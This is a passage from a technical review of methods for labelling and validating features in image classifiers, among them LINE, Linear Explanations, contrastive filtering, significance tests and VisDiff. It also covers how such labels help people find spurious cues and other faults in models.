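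Six images are little evidence, but O'Mahony and colleagues also applied the idea to two standard datasets. For each class, they took the images with activations near zero, removed those with doubtful labels, clustered the rest and inspected the clusters. For a hair-colour classifier trained on celebrity photographs, one cluster contained blonde people with masculine features, and only 1% of the training images showed blonde men.

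Retraining the classifier's last layer on balanced data from the clusters raised accuracy on the group that the model handled worst from 47.8% to 85.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 90.9%. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

These gains show that the middling images were useful, but the main comparison doesn't include retraining on the top images. O'Mahony and colleagues also studied only output neurons, where an activation near zero often means the classifier is uncertain. A hidden feature has no such midpoint, so someone would have to decide which activations to inspect.

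### Generating rival concepts

Bykov and colleagues had to suspect Chinese text before they could test for it. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, automates the search for rival labels. One of their examples is a neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes:

1. LINE ranks the ImageNet class names by how strongly real images of each class activate the neuron. It keeps the top five and five random ones, and scores all ten again on generated images. "Pool table" led with 0.88, ahead of "dumbbell" with 0.72 and "barbell" with 0.62.
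2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the list of scores and proposes another concept.
3. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, varying the angle and lighting.
4. The neuron's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score, and the loop returns to the second step.

The first two proposals, "parallel bars" and "flat surface", scored 0.35 and 0.11. The third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and none of the next seven scored above 0.72. LINE then prompted the language model to summarise the three best concepts. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66, so "weightlifting" became the label.

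Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with earlier methods on six combinations of model and training data, using 100 neurons for each. The table gives the averages. AUC and MAD use generated images, and the correlation, like SCS, uses real ones.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE without the loop | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
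| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.030 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

INVERT's correlation here is the average of its six published results. The paper's overall figure, 0.024, doesn't match them. A bug also affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two vision transformers.

The AUC and MAD results somewhat overstate how well LINE performs. Both measures can favour narrow labels, and LINE chose its labels using the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, its AUC fell to 0.93, which was still well above the scores of the other methods.

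The correlation is more informative, and the loop barely improved it. Without the loop, LINE takes the best class name from the starting list, and this version did better than full LINE in three of the six settings. Most of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect therefore seems to come from testing class names directly on the neuron, not from the language model's proposals. All the correlations are also very low. A correlation of 0.047 means the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation.

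LINE took between six and nine minutes per neuron on a data-centre GPU, and image generation accounted for 88% of the time in the runs that Zaigrajew and colleagues timed step by step. At the speed they measured for the ResNet-50, labelling a layer of 2,048 neurons would take nearly ten days on one GPU, and labelling an SAE with 49,152 units would take almost eight months.

### Editing images

A generated picture of a concept can still differ from a real photograph in many ways. Editing the photograph comes closer to changing one thing at a time. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a model to remove the labelled object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing a volcano brought one neuron's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another neuron.

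These are selected examples, and the edits often needed checking by hand because the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed something else. Some edited images also had a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself.

Removing the labeled concept from an image should work well for catching labels that name a co-occurring concept. If a feature that detects cartons is labeled "cat", removing the cat will leave the activation high. Removal works less well for catching labels that are too generic. If a feature detects the cords of a komondor's coat, removing the dog also removes the cords, so the label "dog" would pass. Replacing the komondor with a poodle would be a better test.

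MAIA, a 2024 system, leaves such choices to a language model that accepts images. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, the model has tools for selecting example images, generating new ones and editing them. For the carton feature, the model could start with the top images and the guess "cat", then generate images of a cat on a sofa and an empty carton. If only the carton activated the feature, the model would drop "cat" and perhaps try "wooden crate" next.

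This flexibility should help MAIA find tests that a fixed procedure doesn't include, but Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such systems are complex and harder to interpret. MAIA also hasn't clearly produced better labels. In the human study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, it did worse than Linear Explanations.

### Could the match be due to chance?

If a concept is unrelated to a feature, the images that show the concept should be scattered randomly through the ranking by activation, which gives an AUC near 0.5. The Mann–Whitney U test calculates how often random scattering would produce an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one.

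Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show the concept. Chance alone then gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.04, so any value above 0.58 is significant at the 5% level. In an example from Bykov and colleagues, a poor label for one neuron fails the test with a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels for that neuron have p-values below 0.005.

The usual 5% significance level is too lenient for a label that a method has picked from a long list. If a feature were unrelated to all 1,473 concepts, about 74 would still pass by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of concepts corrects for this and raises the required AUC in the example from 0.58 to about 0.67. Testing the chosen label on new images also avoids the problem.

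Even then, passing the test means only that the label is related to the feature. Suppose a feature activates only on 50 images of komondors, a breed of dog, in a dataset where 11.8% of images show dogs. If the feature had nothing to do with dogs, the chance that all 50 images would show dogs is about 0.118⁵⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁶. "Dog" therefore passes easily, although it is too broad. Bykov and colleagues report that all the INVERT labels in their later examples, including "African chameleon", were significant.

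The test is more useful with a narrower comparison. Comparing komondors only with other dogs would show whether the feature distinguishes the breed. If it doesn't, "dog" is probably the better label.

### Features with several triggers

Many features are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. Oikarinen and Weng found a ResNet-50 neuron that responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. Its label starts with "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". A label based on the top images would miss the animals.

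Averaging the top images can also hide both triggers. Suppose half of them show mushrooms and half show water towers, and CLIP's vectors for the two are perpendicular. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A vague label such as "outdoor object", with a similarity of 0.6 to each trigger, would have a similarity of 0.85 to the average and rank first.

A contrast check can wrongly remove the label for a real trigger. If dogs activate the skiing neuron, but weakly enough to fall below its mean activation, photographs of dogs can serve as contrast images. The check would then count "dog" as spurious.

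Compositional labels can name several triggers. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives the example "((Cat AND White) OR Dog)". The OR joins separate triggers, and the AND describes a feature that needs two things together, such as a cat in a carton.

Their method divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and looks for the best formula of up to three concepts for each, so it can describe strong and weak activations differently. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) turns these formulas into a prediction by taking the middle of the range whose formula fits the image.

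Earlier versions of this approach needed people to outline every concept in every image. La Rosa and Gilpin use a segmentation model that accepts any list of concepts, and in a ResNet-18 its outlines worked about as well as human ones. But the formulas described the neurons poorly with either kind of outline. In the highest range, the regions that fitted the formula contained only 21% of the neuron's activations with the model's outlines and 18% with human ones. The formulas may need more than three concepts, or the list may lack the right ones.

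Allowing more concepts also makes it easier to fit a label by accident. INVERT's 1,473 concepts can form about 532 million combinations of three, so some will match any feature fairly well. These labels need to be tested on images that weren't used to choose them.

LINE already keeps a list of scores, so it can give several descriptions without searching through formulas. Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three best concepts with "and", which raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, a much larger gain than the loop achieved. They didn't make this the main version because the three concepts can be synonyms and the result can be hard to read. LINE may also miss a trigger. Once "weightlifting" had scored well, the language model kept proposing related ideas and never proposed one that would explain why pool tables activated the neuron.

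Another option is to split the feature instead of lengthening its label. *DUNE* (2026) tries to separate the triggers of polysemantic neurons, and scores units by how well a single concept predicts their activations on new images. A low score could also flag features that need more than one label, but it might only mean that the right concept was missing from the list.

### Choosing a check

Linear Explanations can detect the widest range of errors with little effort, so it suits checking a whole layer. Image editing is better suited to the few labels someone intends to rely on.

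| Check | Data needed | Cost | Errors it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT | Images with known labels | Low | Generic and co-occurring labels |
| Linear Explanations | Images and a list of concepts, with human labels or SigLIP | Low | Generic, narrow and co-occurring labels; missing triggers |
| Looking at middling activations | Any images | Someone's time | Missing triggers |
| Generated rivals, as in LINE | A language model and an image generator | Six to nine minutes per feature | Generic and co-occurring labels |
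| Removing the concept | An image editor | Editing, plus checks by hand | Co-occurring labels |
| Significance test | Images with known labels | Very low | Labels unrelated to the feature |
| Compositional labels | Outlines of each concept | A search for every feature | Missing triggers; triggers that must appear together |

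## Do filtered labels help people find a model's faults?

A label describes what activates a feature, but finding a fault also requires knowing how the feature affected the model's output. This effect is easy to calculate for the last layer of a classifier. For each class, the layer multiplies every feature's activation by a weight and adds the products to get a score. To explain a wrong prediction, Kalibhat and colleagues find the features with the largest products for the predicted class and read their FALCON labels.

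### A goose classified as a wing

Kalibhat and colleagues give the example of a goose photograph that a classifier built on SimCLR classified as "wing", the ImageNet class for aircraft wings. They suggest that the model associated an aircraft-like shape, and perhaps the sky behind it, with that class and missed the finer features of a goose.

The table shows the calculation with invented numbers for four features. The last column is each feature's product for "wing" minus its product for "goose".

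| Feature responds to | Activation | Weight for "wing" | Weight for "goose" | Product for "wing" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.40 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft shape | 0.30 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| White surfaces | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Feathers | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.02 | −0.23 |

"Wing" beats "goose" by 1.44 to 0.90. The sky feature has the largest product, so someone following FALCON's procedure would look at it first. But it adds almost as much to "goose" as to "wing", so it hardly affects the choice between them. Without the aircraft-shape feature, "goose" would have won by 0.21. When the correct class is known, the difference between a feature's products for the two classes explains the error better than its product for the predicted class alone. In the real model, the sky feature might favour "wing" much more strongly, and it would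 then be part of the fault.

The calculation finds the responsible feature, but people still need a good label to understand the fault. Suppose the aircraft-shape feature had the label "white", one of the most frequent words in FALCON's labels. The word might fit both the aircraft and the goose, but it wouldn't help people predict the next mistake. With the label "aircraft shape", someone could predict that the model will also misclassify other gliding birds and will do better on geese standing in grass, and could check this with new photographs.

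"Sky" would also be a bad label for the aircraft-shape feature, because it would draw people's attention to the wrong cue. The label would be correct for a feature that responds to the sky, and would then describe part of the fault that Kalibhat and colleagues suspect.

Even a good label may not fit the image being explained. For example, a feature labelled "aircraft" could be active on an image of a goose. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) proposes giving each label an error margin, which estimates how likely an image that activates the neuron is to show the labelled concept. If that likelihood is low, people would know not to assume that the image shows an aircraft.

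Kalibhat and colleagues give several other examples, and the causes they suggest would need different fixes. Most of a green mamba is out of sight in one picture, and the model relied on the tree and branch. Another picture fits both "cinema" and "theatre curtain", so the error may only reflect an incomplete label in the dataset. They think texture misled the model on a perfume bottle and a football helmet. They suggest fine-tuning such models on synthetic images made from the relevant concepts, but don't test this.

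They chose all of these examples themselves and don't report how often FALCON's labels led to a plausible cause. They also don't compare the filtered labels with unfiltered ones, or change the suspected cue to see whether the prediction changes. The examples show how a diagnosis could work, but are weak evidence that filtering improves it.

### Skin lesions

Bouanani and colleagues tested contrastive labels on WhyLesion-CLIP, a dermatology model they used to study melanoma detection. They trained an SAE on its activations for ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 magnified photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. They labelled 64 of the SAE's features, using 16 highly activating images and 16 contrast images for each.

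The baseline vocabulary included the collection's eight diagnostic classes, and GPT-5.2 wrote more candidate labels with and without the contrast images. The table shows the average SCS in percent, using a separate dermatology model instead of SigLIP.

| Method | Baseline vocabulary | Plus labels written without contrast images | Plus labels written with contrast images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.49 | 22.84 | 22.88 |
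| SemanticLens | 18.34 | 15.98 | 20.00 |
| Linear Explanations | 13.97 | 12.89 | 18.48 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.65 | 21.55 | 25.33 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.17 | 18.07 | 21.56 |

With the baseline vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect did best without contrast images, and CSP at full strength did worst. Bouanani and colleagues attribute CSP's low score to over-projection, because the paired images had an average similarity of 0.96 and so shared much of the useful information.

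The vocabulary also seems to have mattered. With the baseline vocabulary, CSP scored below SemanticLens, which uses no projection, at all ten values of γ that Bouanani and colleagues tried. With either set of GPT-5.2's candidates, it scored above SemanticLens at all ten. This may be because the baseline list had few words for what remained after the projection. When the contrastive candidates were available, the methods chose a generated label for 55 to 62 of the 64 features, so the baseline list probably described most features poorly.

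The best result, 25.33, came from CSP at γ = 0.5 with the contrastive candidates. CLIP-Dissect scored 22.88 with the same candidates, and each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Bouanani and colleagues report that the contrastive candidates raised SCS by 35% on average across the five rows. Much of that average comes from CSP at full strength, which gained 77% from a very low score, while CLIP-Dissect gained 6%.

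Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", while CSP labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks". The first label would suggest to an auditor that the model had picked up on the photographic technique, a possible source of misleading cues. The second would probably worry the auditor less, because it names something on the patient's body that could be medically relevant.

The contrast images are a good reason to prefer the second label. But Bouanani and colleagues didn't test whether the feature affects the diagnosis, and they don't report having a dermatologist check the label. Their study therefore gives some evidence about the accuracy of the labels, but they didn't use the labels to find a fault in the model.

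### Comparing errors with correct predictions

People can also look for faults without labelling any features, by comparing the images a model gets wrong with those it gets right. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced Bias-to-Text, which does this one class at a time. It captions the misclassified images, extracts common keywords and scores each keyword a by

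score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images)

where sim is the average CLIP similarity. This is the same subtraction that Bouanani and colleagues tried with highly activating and contrast images, but here the model's errors decide which images go in each set.

Kim and colleagues tested this comparison on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. For the waterbird class, "bird" scored −0.09 because it fitted both sets about equally well, while "forest" scored 2.27 and "bamboo" 2.85. The comparison rejected a generic word and kept the words for the background that caused errors.

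A keyword's score also has a reported correlation of −0.95 with the model's accuracy on images that match the keyword. Both measures use CLIP similarity to separate the same correct and incorrect images, so this correlation is less impressive than it looks. A better test is whether the keywords are useful for another purpose.

CLIP can classify images by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", and Kim and colleagues added keywords to these phrases. Keywords with positive scores raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of Waterbirds images from 50.3% to 61.7%, while keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, positive keywords raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 76.2% to 80.0%, and negative ones lowered it to 72.9%. This is fairly direct evidence that the score separates useful words from useless ones,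 although the words describe groups of images, not features.

Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to repair classifiers. They used CLIP to sort the training images into groups by keyword, such as waterbirds in forests, and then retrained the classifiers with DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The table gives accuracies in per cent for this approach, standard training, DRO with the datasets' own group labels, and CNC, a method that infers the groups without words.

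| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| CNC | 88.8 | 89.9 | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| DRO with Bias-to-Text groups | 90.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| DRO with known groups | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |

The keywords worked as well as the known group labels, so they were good enough to repair these two faults. But CNC achieved most of the same improvement without any words, which suggests that the keywords are useful mainly because people can read and check them. Researchers already knew about both faults, so the test doesn't show how well people would do with an unfamiliar one.

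Kim and colleagues did find some less familiar patterns in ImageNet, such as CLIP's tendency to mistake ants on flowers for bees. Through the keyword "bee" for images labelled "fly", they also found that some of those images really showed bees, so the fault was in the dataset and not in the model.

### VisDiff and its successors

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a method for comparing any two sets of images. VisDiff captions 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 uses the captions to suggest descriptions that may be true more often of the first set. CLIP then scores each description on all the images, and VisDiff drops descriptions whose scores do not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two sets.

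Dunlap and colleagues built a test of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. In the hardest 50 pairs, the differences were as subtle as that between people practising yoga and people meditating, both in the mountains. Partial matches earned half marks. VisDiff's first description scored 61% on the hardest pairs, and the best of its first five scored 80%. On the easiest 50, the scores were 88% and 99%.

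A model makes mistakes for many reasons, so sets of its errors are rarely as uniform as these sets. Dunlap and colleagues imitated this variety by swapping images between the sets. When they swapped about 30% of the images, the first description still scored 49% on the hard pairs, compared with 63% in the same experiment without swapping.

The benchmark also tested a variant in which a model generated descriptions from the difference between the two sets' average vectors. Its first description scored 12% on the hard pairs, but 68% on pairs where one set mostly had an added style or condition, such as sketches compared with photographs. Dunlap and colleagues explain that subtracting "an image" from "clipart of an image" leaves "clipart", whereas subtracting "dog" from "cat" leaves nothing meaningful. For features, subtraction may likewise work better when the contrast images only lack the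 trigger than when they show something else in its place.

To find faults, Dunlap and colleagues compared ImageNet images that both a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 had misclassified with correctly classified ones. The two best descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". They then used an object detector to check whether accuracy was lower on images with people:

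| Model | Images with people | Images without people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% |
| Both combined | 74.86% | 77.32% |

The check supports the description, but the gaps are only 2.5 to 3.6 points, so the presence of people can explain only a small share of the errors. It also doesn't show that having people in a photograph causes the errors, because photographs with people may also be more cluttered.

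Later work has extended this approach. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaces the separate captions with a graph that describes each whole set, and it produced better descriptions in five of six cases on VisDiff's image pairs. *RadDiff* (2026) adapts VisDiff to radiology images. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for errors in object detection and segmentation, which often depend on how objects are arranged. It generates explanations and tests them statistically against the errors.

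A method that starts from a model's errors needs enough of them to compare. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation images often contain the same misleading cue as the training images, so a model that relies on the cue still scores well. If all the wolves in a validation set stand in snow and no other animals do, a classifier that detects snow makes no mistakes on wolves, and Bias-to-Text has no misclassified wolf images to caption. A feature that responds to snow would still be active, so its label could reveal the cue before the model fails.

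### Can a filter hide a real cue?

This advantage disappears if the filter removes "snow" from the label. Even a filter based on the feature's activation rather than on relevance to the task can hide a cue when the feature responds to an object and its background together.

Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 0.15 and responds to aircraft and sky as follows:

| | Sky | No sky |
|---|---|---|
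| Aircraft | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| No aircraft | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The images that highly activate the feature show aircraft in the sky. The most similar images with below-mean activation show empty skies, so a contrast check removes "sky" and leaves "aircraft". That label is correct but incomplete, because the sky raises the feature's activation on aircraft from 0.4 to 1.0. Someone reading the label wouldn't learn that the model may fail to recognise an aircraft in a hangar. Pictures of aircraft in hangars would reveal the problem, but they activate the feature above its mean, so the check can't use them as contrast images.

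*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* warns that the absence of an explanation doesn't prove that a model ignores a concept or bias. If a filtered label also listed the removed words, such as "sky", an auditor could edit the sky out of a few photographs and see whether the prediction changes.

Another precaution is to search for background cues separately. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average vector of a class from the vector of each image in that class, which is meant to remove the main object and leave the surroundings. It then groups similar images, and a vision-language model describes each group in five words. This method tries to identify backgrounds that CSP could remove because the highly activating and contrast images share them. But if nearly all the pictures of aircraft include sky, the class average includes sky too, and the subtraction removes it. The few pictures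 without sky should then stand out, which may be enough to reveal the problem.

A caption may not mention a small cue, such as the metal token in a chest X-ray. *ViG-Bias* (2024) extends Bias-to-Text by using visual explanations to direct the captioning model to the parts of the image that influenced the classifier. This should help with such cues.

### Studies with people

None of these experiments measured whether reading filtered labels helped people predict or fix a model's errors, and a short literature search found no study that did. In two studies, people did similar tasks, but with other kinds of explanation.

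*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) tested whether visual interpretations helped people guess which wrong label a classifier had given an image. The same task would work with feature labels instead.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants tried to improve classifiers that base their predictions on recognisable concepts. They looked through the concepts each model used and marked those that seemed irrelevant, such as snow for a wolf. People can't make this kind of repair if a filter has already deleted background labels like "snow".

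To test whether filtered labels help, researchers could train a classifier with a known misleading cue and show participants the classifier's most influential features with filtered labels, unfiltered labels or only the images that activate them strongly. Participants would then predict the classifier's answers on new pictures and mark the features they would remove. Because the cue is known, the researchers could count how often each kind of explanation revealed it and how often the filter hid it.
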